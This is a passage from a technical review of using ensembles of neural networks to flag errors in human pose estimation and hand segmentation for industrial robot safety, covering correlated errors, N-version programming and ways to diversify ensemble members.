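| Keypoint | False, hourglass alone | Correct, ensemble | False, ensemble | Uncertain, ensemble | Wrong among accepted |
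|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3.0 | 95.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Shoulder | 5.3 | 92.3 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Elbow | 12.3 | 81.2 | 6.4 | 12.4 | 7.3 |
| Wrist | 18.0 | 75.3 | 8.1 | 16.6 | 9.7 |
| Hip | 13.8 | 80.7 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 9.5 |
| Knee | 19.1 | 73.0 | 7.9 | 19.1 | 9.8 |
| Ankle | 22.9 | 68.5 | 8.4 | 23.1 | 10.9 |
| All | 12.9 | 81.7 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 6.9 |

Wrist errors are usually the most serious, because the hands tend to be the part of the body nearest the robot. The ensemble removed more than half of the hourglass network's wrist errors, but it rejected one in six wrist estimates, and almost one in ten of those it accepted was still wrong. It was least effective for the hips, removing only 38% of the errors. A hip has no sharp outline under clothing, so the two networks may make similar errors in locating it.

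### Which networks work well together

Schlosser also tested other combinations to find out whether the architecture or the training matters more. The hourglass network and HRNet each had two versions. One was trained to output an empty heatmap for keypoints that annotators had left unmarked, and the other's training ignored those keypoints. A fifth network, FPD, was a slimmer hourglass trained partly to imitate a larger network. It was the most accurate of the five, with 11.0% false keypoints.

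Most of the benefit came from training the networks separately. Two hourglass networks of identical design had 12.9% and 12.6% false keypoints on their own and 6.7% as an ensemble. Pairs with different architectures had 5.9% to 6.3% false keypoints, compared with 6.5% to 6.7% for pairs with the same or nearly the same architecture.

The advantage of pairing different architectures is less certain, because those pairs also tended to reject more keypoints. Of the keypoints they accepted, 6.7% to 7.0% were wrong, compared with 7.1% to 7.5% for the other pairs. The average gap is about a third of a percentage point, and the false rates of the two hourglass networks differ by nearly as much, so another round of training could change the result.

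Ensembles of three networks missed fewer errors. The two hourglass networks with an HRNet had the lowest false rate, with 4.2% false, 79.1% correct and 16.7% uncertain keypoints, so about 5% of the accepted keypoints were wrong. Replacing the HRNet with FPD gave 4.7% false and 81.9% correct keypoints. Schlosser takes this as further evidence for mixing architectures, because HRNet reduced the false rate more than FPD did even though FPD was the better network.

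HRNet may have removed more false keypoints than FPD simply because it made the software reject more keypoints. The two hourglass networks alone had 83.9% correct and 6.7% false keypoints. Adding FPD removed 2.0 percentage points of false keypoints and 2.0 points of correct ones, whereas adding HRNet removed 2.5 points of false keypoints and 4.8 points of correct ones. HRNet makes more mistakes of its own, and each can cause the ensemble to reject a correct keypoint, since disagreement from one network is enough for a rejection. Because a weak network can lower the false rate this way, an engineer choosing a third network should compare candidates at the same percentage of correct keypoints, which Schlosser did not do for these ensembles.

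### A single network did almost as well

Schlosser also tested two ways of detecting errors from one network's heatmaps. The simpler way rejects a keypoint if the highest value in its heatmap is below a fixed threshold. The other compares the whole heatmap with the ideal blob that would be the training target for a keypoint at the chosen position. The simpler way worked better for both networks, although the whole heatmap in principle provides more information, such as a second peak that may mark another plausible position.

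To compare the heatmap method with the ensemble, Schlosser chose the threshold so that the heatmap method also kept 81.7% correct keypoints. With this method, the hourglass network had 6.2% false keypoints and HRNet had 8.4%, compared with 6.1% for the ensemble. Adding HRNet to the hourglass network therefore reduced false keypoints by only 0.1 percentage points compared with using the hourglass network's own heatmaps. Abe and colleagues similarly found that disagreement between image classifiers added little information beyond the classifiers' own uncertainty.

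This result is a serious objection to using the ensemble where heatmaps are available, but the test conditions favoured a single network. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, and a network's confidence is most reliable on images like those it was trained on. Schlosser also picked the heatmap threshold using the test results, whereas an engineer would have to set it in advance and could not be sure of keeping 81.7% of keypoints correct in a new factory. The ensemble's constant of 0.5 was set before the test, and its limit adapts to the person's size in the image, which a heatmap's highest value does not measure. HRNet's much weaker result also shows that some networks' heatmaps are less informative than others.

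The ensemble has the practical advantage of working with networks that output only coordinates. For such networks a heatmap threshold is not an option.

### What happened when the images were noisy

Ensemble members should disagree more on images unlike their training data. Schlosser tested this by adding random noise to the test images. The software added a separate random number to each of a pixel's three colour values, which range from 0 to 1, and clipped the results to that range. The standard deviation of the random numbers rose from 0 to 0.8 in 17 steps. At 0.3, the dissertation's example image is very grainy, and the hourglass network still finds the head and shoulders but misplaces many other keypoints.

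Without error detection, both networks produced many more false keypoints as the noise increased. The ensemble kept the number of false keypoints low at every noise level, but its correct keypoints fell below 40% of the total at noise levels of 0.3 and above, and below 20% at 0.5 and above. Schlosser concludes that the method was labelling almost every keypoint as unreliable rather than selectively picking out the errors.

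This is the right response for safety, because a robot that can't locate a person should stop. But the robot would stop nearly all the time, so the factory could not use it. The test also gives no reason to prefer an ensemble, since thresholds on the single networks' heatmaps kept false keypoints low too.

Schlosser then retrained the networks with noise added to half of the training images. The retrained ensemble kept far more correct keypoints on noisy test images, so it became usable at noise levels where it had previously rejected almost everything. The number of false keypoints it kept now rose slightly with the noise. Schlosser's explanation is that the original networks' output became so senseless under heavy noise that its errors were easy to detect. The retrained networks still produced plausible poses, which made wrong positions harder to detect.

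This remedy works only for noise that the engineer has anticipated. In tests without error detection, Schlosser trained networks with noise that changed a pixel's three colour values by the same amount, then tested them with noise that changed each value separately. They often did worse than networks trained without noise. A factory would have to identify the kinds of noise that may appear in its camera images, such as grain in poor light, and train for each.

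### What the benchmark leaves out

All these percentages describe keypoints on people whom an annotator had already found. Schlosser cropped the images using the boxes supplied with the dataset, so the results don't account for people a detector would miss. On a robot, a detector would normally make the crops and pass the same ones to every member of the ensemble. If it missed someone, the ensemble would have no keypoint positions to compare for that person. Using several different detectors might help, but the software would then have to match detections of the same person. Schlosser leaves images with several people to future research, including the problems of missed people and keypoints assigned to the wrong person.

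The test also omits keypoints that the annotators did not mark. In the test images, 85.3% of these are ankles or knees. Schlosser argues that many of them lie outside the picture, and that this should not happen in a work area that cameras cover properly. That is reasonable for a ceiling camera above an open floor, but workers' legs are often hidden behind benches and machines. The percentages give little information about whether the ensemble would reject a guessed position for a hidden ankle.

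The images are also two-dimensional and do not form a sequence. Two networks can agree on a wrist's position in the image while the robot's software assigns it the wrong depth. Schlosser suggests applying the method to each image from a pair of cameras and then calculating positions in space, but the errors added by this calculation would need their own analysis. Successive images from a robot's camera are very similar, so an error that both networks make in one image may last for many images. Comparing each new position with earlier ones could expose sudden jumps, although Schlosser warns that an earlier error could then make a later one harder to detect.

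The percentages do not show how far outside the PCKh limit the false keypoints were. Schlosser recognises that this definition of correctness is poorly suited to safety applications. Elsewhere in the dissertation, he trains a network to predict an upper bound for each keypoint's error, and he also presents a method for calculating distances on time when results arrive late. No experiment has combined either method with the ensemble.

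### Newer networks and newer ensembles

The hourglass network dates from 2016 and HRNet from 2019. Jocher and colleagues describe several later estimators, including ViTPose, which uses the transformer architecture, and RTMPose, which runs in real time. Schlosser's comparison uses only coordinates, so an engineer could apply it to these estimators or to YOLO26, but the earlier percentages would no longer hold. More accurate networks make fewer errors for an ensemble to catch, and the ensemble's value depends on how many of the remaining errors its networks share.

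Some recent work uses the uncertainty output of a single network instead of an ensemble. Thumm and colleagues, for example, take the likely spread of each keypoint from YOLO26. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, leave a trained YOLO pose model unchanged and add small output networks that predict this spread. They regard ensembles as a way to detect out-of-distribution inputs, whereas their method describes the errors to expect on familiar inputs. They also note that there is no widely adopted protocol for testing such estimates. Without one, Schlosser's percentages are hard to compare with results for newer methods.

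Researchers still use ensembles to study animal behaviour, where laboratories often have only a few hundred labelled images. *Lightning Pose* (Biderman, Whiteway and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Ensemble Kalman Smoother. Several networks each locate a body part, such as a mouse's paw, in every image of a recording. The software takes the median of their positions and the variance between them, then fits a smooth path to the medians. It gives less weight to positions with a high variance, so it does not need to reject doubtful positions outright. Biderman and colleagues found that the variance between networks was a better signal of model uncertainty than the networks' confidence scores, so Schlosser's near tie between the ensemble and the hourglass network's heatmaps is not a general rule.

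In *An uncertainty-aware framework for data-efficient multi-view animal pose estimation*, Aharon, Lee and colleagues (2025) improved the smoother for recordings from several viewpoints. They tested it on mice, flies and chickadees, with networks trained on 200 labelled frames. The median of the networks' predictions was more accurate than the individual networks, and the improved smoother was more accurate still. A robot could not use this smoother unchanged, because it corrects each position using later images as well as earlier ones.

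To reduce computation, Aharon and colleagues also trained a single network, so that only one has to run on each image. They selected images on which the smoother had little uncertainty and added its positions to the original training labels. The resulting network was more accurate than any of the original ones, though less accurate than the full ensemble with the smoother. A robot that used this network alone would have no disagreement between networks to measure.

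The variance between the networks was sometimes low even though their shared position was wrong. Aharon and colleagues therefore check each position against the other viewpoints. The software uses those viewpoints to predict where the keypoint should appear, then divides the distance between the predicted and actual positions by the expected spread. If the result is above a threshold, such as 5, the software doubles the variance and recalculates until the result is low enough. For example, if the networks place a paw 30 pixels from where the other views predict it, with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, the first result is 15, ignoring the other views' uncertainty. Four doublings of the variance raise the standard deviation to 8 pixels and lower the result to 3.75.

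In one example, the networks agreed closely on a wrong position in the top view. The smoother could not correct it, but the increased variance marked it as unreliable. With only one viewpoint, the software would have had no other prediction to compare it with, and the variance would have stayed low.

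## What happens when all the networks make the same mistake?

Disagreement between an ensemble's networks cannot reveal an error they all share, such as when every network mistakes the same door handle for a wrist. If the networks made mistakes independently, such errors would be rare, and each added network would make them rarer. The published pose results show that real networks' mistakes are far from independent.

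### How often do pose networks fail together?

Alone, the hourglass network misplaced 12.9% of keypoints and HRNet misplaced 14.6%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1.9% of keypoints (0.129 × 0.146). Schlosser's ensemble accepted wrong positions for 6.1% of keypoints. The table repeats the calculation for several body parts. All columns except the last are percentages.

| Keypoint | Hourglass wrong | HRNet wrong | Both wrong if independent | Accepted and wrong | Ratio |
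|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Shoulder | 5.3 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| Hip | 13.8 | 15.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Wrist | 18.0 | 19.6 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| Ankle | 22.9 | 25.3 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| All | 12.9 | 14.6 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 3.2 |

The head has the highest ratio partly because head errors are rare. If HRNet had repeated every head error of the hourglass network, the ratio would have been about 30, whereas the ankle's ratio could not have exceeded 4. Adding a third network also helps less than it would if errors were independent. Two hourglass networks and an HRNet would then all be wrong on 0.24% of keypoints, but that ensemble accepted wrong positions for 4.2%.

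The comparison is rough, because the 6.1% includes some keypoints that only one network got wrong. Suppose the limit is 23 pixels and the networks miss a wrist by 20 and 40 pixels in the same direction. Only the second network is wrong, but the two are 20 pixels apart, so the software accepts their average, which is 30 pixels off. The 6.1% also leaves out keypoints that both networks misplaced in different directions, because the software rejected them. Networks with independent errors would usually misplace a keypoint in different directions, so the figure to compare with 6.1% is probably well below 1.9%.

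Some shared errors may also be mistakes in the test's labels. *The Influence of Faulty Labels in Data Sets on Human Pose Estimation* (2024) documents labelling errors in commonly used datasets. If an annotator marked the wrong ankle and both networks found the correct one, the test wrongly counts an error for each network.

Even networks with nothing in common would fail together more often than the product of their error rates, because some images are hard for every network. If 80% of keypoints are easy, with an error rate of 3%, and the other 20% are hard, with an error rate of 53%, each network is wrong on 13% of keypoints overall. Two networks are both wrong on 0.09% of the easy keypoints and 28% of the hard ones. That is 5.7% of all keypoints, compared with the 1.7% expected from 0.13 × 0.13. In general, the probability that both fail is the square of the average error rate plus the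 variance of the error rate across keypoints. Adding networks does little to fix this unless different images are hard for the new ones.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana study language models that check one another's answers, and their *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives a formula that also works for pose networks:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. If every accepted wrong keypoint counts as an error by both networks, ρ is about 0.36 for the hourglass network and HRNet. The correlation then accounts for 4.2 of the 6.1 percentage points.

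The ensemble was still useful. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures a system's redundancy as the gain it achieves divided by the gain expected if failures were independent. With independent failures, the ensemble would have reduced the hourglass network's 12.9% by 11.0 percentage points. It reduced it by 6.8 points, or about 62% of the expected gain.

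### An older lesson from software

Software engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and compares their outputs. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold, much as a robot might stop when its networks disagree. Engineers had already made hardware more reliable by duplicating it, which works because parts tend to wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundancy does not automatically work as well for software, whose faults are in the design.

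*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program analysed simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

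The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. More than half of these joint failures involved at least three programs, and eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

The shared faults were subtle and occurred at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding made them differ in borderline cases. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer considered only one of these angles. The specification caused neither mistake. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people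 make mistakes in the same places.

The result angered supporters of the method, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. They objected that the programs were short and that the students who wrote them had not followed a disciplined development process. In their own experiment at UCLA, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, many of the faults that caused programs to fail together had looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. They also argued that the UCLA specification prescribed algorithms in such detail that the programs had little room to differ.

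A group led by NASA later ran 20 programs, developed by a method similar to UCLA's, on 921,000 inputs. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes dependent failures as a robust result that experiments for NASA, the nuclear industry and others have replicated.

Mark Joseph argued that when several versions fail on the same input, the system produces a wrong output only if their errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output has also failed, which is true of a flight control system because it must keep working. Joseph's objection is stronger for a robot that can stop safely. If two networks estimate different wrong positions for a person's wrist, the software rejects both and the robot can stop.

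N-version programming also improved reliability considerably, even though the versions did not fail independently. According to the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply, combinations of three programs failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with 700 for a single program. If failures had been independent, the combinations would have failed on about 1 per million. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports Hatton's similar finding that several versions can be worth having even when their failures are correlated. However, the gain should not be calculated by multiplying the versions' failure rates, because that assumes independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

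### Where shared errors come from

Separately trained networks often have more in common than separately written programs. The members of an ordinary deep ensemble all learn from the same photographs. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, notes that this makes them statistically dependent if one treats the dataset itself as a random sample. If the photographs leave out a situation, no member learns from it, although the members may still respond to it differently because they started from different random weights.

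Bad labels are worse, because every network learns the same wrong answer from them. If annotators habitually marked hips too high, the networks would all place hips too high and agree with one another. A benchmark labelled by the same people would count those positions as correct, so the error would show up only when someone compared the positions with a real person's body.

Networks can also share a pretrained backbone, the part that extracts visual features from the image. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) examines ensembles whose members all use one backbone and differ only in how they weight its features, so their disagreement comes only from the weighting. In theory, such an ensemble should cope fairly well with corrupted images, which the backbone can still represent, but be poor at detecting unfamiliar ones.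 Tests on pretrained vision networks confirmed both predictions. Five networks built on the same unchanged backbone should therefore give weak warnings on unfamiliar images, where model uncertainty is highest.

Ensemble members that share nearly all their weights can lose the disagreement that signals uncertainty. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested a design that saves memory by giving each member only a small set of its own weights. Four such members, trained on handwritten digits, almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar images, while separately trained networks of the same kind did disagree.

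Running one model repeatedly has a similar weakness. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested how well six models that process both images and text could follow a path through an image. Each correct answer was a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. There are too many possible sequences for chance to explain this agreement.

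Finally, all the networks receive the same pixels, which can lack evidence that any network would need. Schlosser gives the example of a person carrying a large box. The left hand may support the box from below or reach around its front, and the image looks the same even though the wrist is in a different place. Schlosser expected that very different networks would often choose different positions in such cases, which would reveal the uncertainty. That is plausible when the two positions are equally likely, but if one grip is much more common in the training photographs, all the networks may learn to guess it.

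Poor image quality does not always cause shared errors. Heavy noise made Schlosser's networks disagree about nearly everything, so the ensemble rejected most keypoints. A sharp image of a half-hidden person may be more dangerous, because it gives each network enough information to predict a convincing pose.

### Do larger networks disagree less?

Disagreement between groups of networks vanishes as the groups grow. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Andreas Kirsch tested how this affects the detection of unfamiliar images. He divided 24 trained image classifiers in several ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. The larger the groups, the worse their disagreement separated familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones.

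Kirsch then trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits, each ensemble with wider internal layers than the last. Accuracy hardly changed, but the members' mutual information fell as the networks widened, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing. Even so, the wider networks were slightly better at telling clothing from digits. This is possible because detection depends on whether unfamiliar images cause more disagreement than familiar ones, and that difference can stay clear even when both amounts are small. The result may not hold for harder images, since Kirsch cites another study in which wider networks of this kind did much worse at detection after training on colour photographs.

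Kirsch suggests, as a hypothesis, that a wide layer averages over many internal parts, which hides their differences from the output. To test this, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by switching off different parts of it. These ten disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks. This fits the hypothesis, but Kirsch accepts that other explanations are possible. A mathematical result also shows that, under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks of one architecture all learn the same function whatever their starting weights.

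Such a collapse can also have causes other than size. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested networks that process data as points joined by links. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and they still agreed on shifted data where their errors grew. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which applies deep ensembles to engineering simulations, also cautions that strongly correlated members give a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

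More accurate models may share more of their remaining mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models, drawn from many, on questions that both had answered wrongly. On one collection of tests, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, about twice the rate predicted by the paper's baselines or more. Models with the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. If pose networks behave the same way, switching to more accurate ones will reduce the total number of errors, but the ensemble will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

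### Ways to make the members differ

Random starting weights and random training order require nothing extra once the engineer has decided to train several networks, and they gave Schlosser most of the benefit. Further measures are worth adding only if they reduce shared errors without making the individual networks much worse.

*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) warns that developers have to make different design choices to reduce dependent failures, because independent development is not the same as design diversity. Gorbett and colleagues' formula separates the correlation between networks from their individual error rates, so it roughly shows the effect of using different architectures in Schlosser's pairs. Pairs of hourglass-type networks have correlations of 0.46 to 0.49, while pairing an hourglass-type network with an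 HRNet gives 0.35 to 0.42. But two HRNets have a correlation of 0.36, so mixing the architectures was no better than using two HRNets.

Different architectures helped more clearly in a larger search. *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (Zaidi, Zela and colleagues, 2021) uses software to choose the architectures for an ensemble of image classifiers. The software trains a pool of networks with different architectures, then builds the ensemble one network at a time, adding whichever most improves the ensemble's predictions on held-out images, until the ensemble is large enough. A network that is only moderately accurate can be chosen if it corrects mistakes that the others make.

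Zaidi and colleagues measured how often pairs of members in 30-member ensembles predicted different classes, as a percentage of the members' average error rate. This was 94.6% when the members had different architectures and 76.7% when they shared one architecture but had different random starts. In another test, the single-architecture ensemble used the best of 15,625 possible architectures. The varied ensemble was still more accurate and better calibrated, although its members were weaker on average.

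Zaidi and colleagues also calculated how well an ensemble would do if someone who knew the right answer picked the best member for each image. This measure is useful for a robot because comparing members can expose an error only if at least one differs from the rest. Their search optimises the average prediction, but an engineer building a warning system could use the same procedure to add the network that most reduces missed errors at a fixed rate of false alarms.

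Lower correlation does not guarantee fewer shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models from five families on true and false claims, using small classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, yet the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so whether the models came from different families mattered little by comparison. For the hourglass network and HRNet, a fall in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce accepted errors from 6.1% to about 5% if neither network became less accurate.

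Members can train on different samples of the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) compared four ways to make members differ and found resampling more effective than adding penalties for similarity. Resampling made Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ensembles worse, but the goal of the Alzheimer's study was diversity, and a member trained on less data can easily be both more different and less accurate. A company with plenty of photographs could train each network on a separate set from different factories, which would also keep one group of annotators from passing its habits on to every member.

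An engineer can train all members together and add a penalty when their outputs or internal features are too similar. With strong networks, this penalty can make correct predictions worse. If two networks both place an elbow correctly at pixel 212, the penalty can make their outputs differ only by moving at least one of them away from the right answer. If the outputs move to 207 and 217, the spread between them doesn't reflect a real error, and a stronger penalty causes false alarms. Weak networks can differ in more useful ways because they make more mistakes that another member could avoid.

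Zaidi and colleagues decided against training the ensemble as one large network. Earlier experiments had found that training the members jointly on a single objective works worse than training them separately, especially when the networks are large. This is a reason to check each member's accuracy before treating more disagreement as an improvement, though it does not rule out every diversity penalty.

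Varying the members' settings is a milder approach. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) attached several small output networks to one language model. Five networks with different settings measured model uncertainty better than fifteen with identical settings, whose predictions converged. This is encouraging for a robot with limited computing power, but errors in the shared language model can still affect every member.

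None of these measures can recover information that the camera did not record. A second camera at another angle may capture the hand behind the box, and a different type of sensor has different weaknesses. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* that water droplets in heavy rain interfere with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, while sun glare can overexpose a camera and fog can reduce its view. Schlosser acknowledges that safety engineers' idea of diversity would favour different inputs, but limited the ensemble to a single image to study the basic problem first.

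The extra sensor does not have to locate every keypoint. A laser scanner near the floor cannot find a wrist, but it can detect the legs of a mechanic whom every pose network has missed, which is the case where comparing networks is least useful. If a pallet also hides the mechanic from the scanner, both methods fail, so the position of the sensors matters as much as their type.

### Can software find a shared error without knowing the truth?

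An error that all the networks share can't be detected from their agreement, but it can be detected when they agree on claims that contradict each other. Gorbett and colleagues gave language models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, because both claims can't be true. This can be proved without looking up the right answer. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this check proved that at least 11% were.

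Body proportions could reveal some of the errors that a robot's networks share. If two networks agree on an elbow and a wrist that are a metre apart in space, they must share an error in at least one of those positions, because no forearm is that long. An engineer could count such cases during normal operation to get a minimum for the rate of shared errors without annotating any images.

The minimum may be far too low. Gorbett and colleagues found that models could also accept the false claim and reject the true one, which passes the check because the two answers are consistent. Classifiers trained on both claims of each pair often made this error. Pose networks learn from images of real bodies, so their mistakes may also look anatomically normal, for example when they assign a colleague's arm to a worker.

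Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to identify shared errors from the models' internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on familiar types of claim but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. A robot maker using this approach would need examples of shared errors from the robot's own workplace, and might have to collect new ones after moving the robot.

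### Deliberate interference

People can also alter an object or an image to make a network fail. Research on image classifiers has repeatedly found that an input designed to fool one network often fools others too, even ones trained separately. This effect, called transfer, tends to be stronger between similar networks, so a diverse ensemble can expose some attacks that near-identical networks would miss. It gives much less protection against an attacker who knows all of its members, and ordinary accuracy tests do not measure how much protection it gives.

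A sensor of another type is usually a better safeguard. A pattern printed on clothing may confuse every camera-based network, but it hardly changes the distance a laser scanner measures. To fool a robot that uses both sensors, an attacker would have to interfere with two different physical measurements.

Vassilev and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, studied cruder interference, including partly covered and vandalised road signs. They ran five object detectors, all trained on the same image collection, on simulated drives towards a stop sign and compared the results with recordings from a real vehicle. Poor light from fog or a low sun harmed the detectors' performance most. Covering objects made their outputs less consistent, and performance fell when objects were covered in bad weather. These results concern damaged signs in general, so they don't show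 whether an attack tailored to one detector would fool the other four.

Disagreement between detectors is a poor alarm when an attack fools all of them. The software used by Vassilev and colleagues sets any detection probability below 0.20 to zero, then calculates the mean and standard deviation of the five detectors' values. If all the detectors miss the sign, the five values are zero and so is the standard deviation, just as it would be if the detectors agreed correctly. The researchers therefore also require the mean to be above a threshold while the vehicle still has room to stop. Stopping from 48 km/h takes about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. This requirement works in a test because the researchers know a sign is there, but a robot looking for people cannot assume that anyone is present.

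## Does disagreement also flag errors about hands, objects and future motion?

A keypoint is a single position, so the distance between two networks' answers measures how much they disagree. Researchers have also built ensembles for sensing tasks with other kinds of output, such as the outline of a hand, a box around a person, the orientation of a bottle or a forecast of where an arm will be in one second. Their uncertainty measures usually rise on unfamiliar inputs, but a robot needs them to rise when the output is wrong, and several of the studies did not test that.

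### Hands in a robot cell

In *Testing human-hand segmentation on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data in human–robot interactions*, Jalayer, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an ensemble to outline hands near an industrial robot arm, a task called segmentation, and to flag outlines that might be wrong. Each network gives every pixel a probability of belonging to a hand, and the software labels the pixel as hand or background based on the average of the networks' probabilities.

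The researchers trained a separate ensemble on each of four public image collections. Each ensemble had four segmentation models, two UNets and two RefineNets. EgoHands and Ego2Hands show everyday activities from a head-mounted camera. HADR has 117,000 computer-generated images of hands near a robot arm, and HAGS has 1,728 real images of people working with a robot, some wearing gloves.

For the test, the researchers filmed one or two people working with a robot arm, using one camera on an operator's helmet and another beside the robot. They marked the hands in 320 images, which included gloves, cluttered tools, motion blur and rare gestures such as interlocked fingers.

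The score was the overlap between the predicted and true hand areas, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. All the ensembles scored above 0.80 on held-out images from their own training collections, but between 0.32 and 0.50 on the new images of one operator with bare hands. If the predicted and true areas are the same size, an overlap of 0.48 means the predicted outline misses about a third of the hand.

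To measure uncertainty, the software calculates the entropy of the members' average probability at each pixel, then averages it over all the pixels labelled as hand. It flags the image if this average entropy is above a threshold. The threshold is set from the held-out images using a common rule for finding outliers: the third quartile of their average entropy plus 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles. The thresholds ranged from 0.221 to 0.292.

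The table compares the ensemble trained on EgoHands, which flagged the smallest share of unfamiliar images, with the one trained on HAGS, which flagged the largest. All the images have cluttered backgrounds. The EgoHands ensemble received images from the helmet camera, and the HAGS ensemble received images taken from the side.

| Test images | Overlap, EgoHands | Flagged, EgoHands | Overlap, HAGS | Flagged, HAGS |
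|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 0.361 | 0% | 0.479 | 0% |
| One operator, gloves | 0.184 | 20% | 0.465 | 0% |
| Two operators | 0.306 | 8% | 0.362 | 75% |
| Two operators, gloves | 0.115 | 41% | 0.346 | 65% |
| Two operators, rare gestures | 0.052 | 51% | 0.238 | 98% |
| Two operators, gloves and rare gestures | 0.058 | 18% | 0.229 | 97% |
| Motion blur | 0.103 | 4% | 0.278 | 50% |

Jalayer and colleagues count a flag as correct if the image shows a condition that was absent from the training images. HAGS includes gloves but never two operators, while EgoHands includes two people but no gloves. By this standard, the ensemble trained on HAGS did well, flagging 77% of the unfamiliar images and none of the familiar ones. The ensemble trained on EgoHands flagged only 27% of its unfamiliar images.

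The flags identified bad outlines less reliably. The EgoHands ensemble had an overlap of 0.361 on images of one operator, and the software flagged none of them. The HAGS ensemble had almost the same overlap on images of two operators, and the software flagged 75% of them. In one image of a single operator, the EgoHands ensemble labelled part of a hammer's wooden handle as a hand, and the software accepted the result. Jalayer and colleagues present this as a sign that the filter does not reject familiar scenes by mistake, but for a robot it would be an undetected error.

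Disagreement was a worse guide to errors on blurred hands. The researchers also calculated the entropy over the true hand pixels, which is possible only with annotated images. For the EgoHands ensemble, this entropy fell from 0.223 on one operator's images to 0.126 on the blurred ones, while the overlap fell from 0.361 to 0.103. The members missed more of the hand pixels but were more certain about them, because they agreed that most of the hand was background.

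A robot cannot tell which pixels belong to a hand, so it has to average disagreement over the pixels that the ensemble labelled as hand. If the ensemble misses a hand completely and labels nothing else as one, there are no pixels to average. If it finds one operator's hand and misses the other's, the average describes only the hand it found. In one test image, the Ego2Hands ensemble found no real hand but labelled parts of the robot and some tools as hands. The software flagged that image only because it had these false hand pixels to measure. Averaging over the whole image would always give a value, but most hands fill less than a tenth of the picture, so disagreement about them barely changes the average. For the HAGS ensemble, the whole-image average stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 in every condition in the table.

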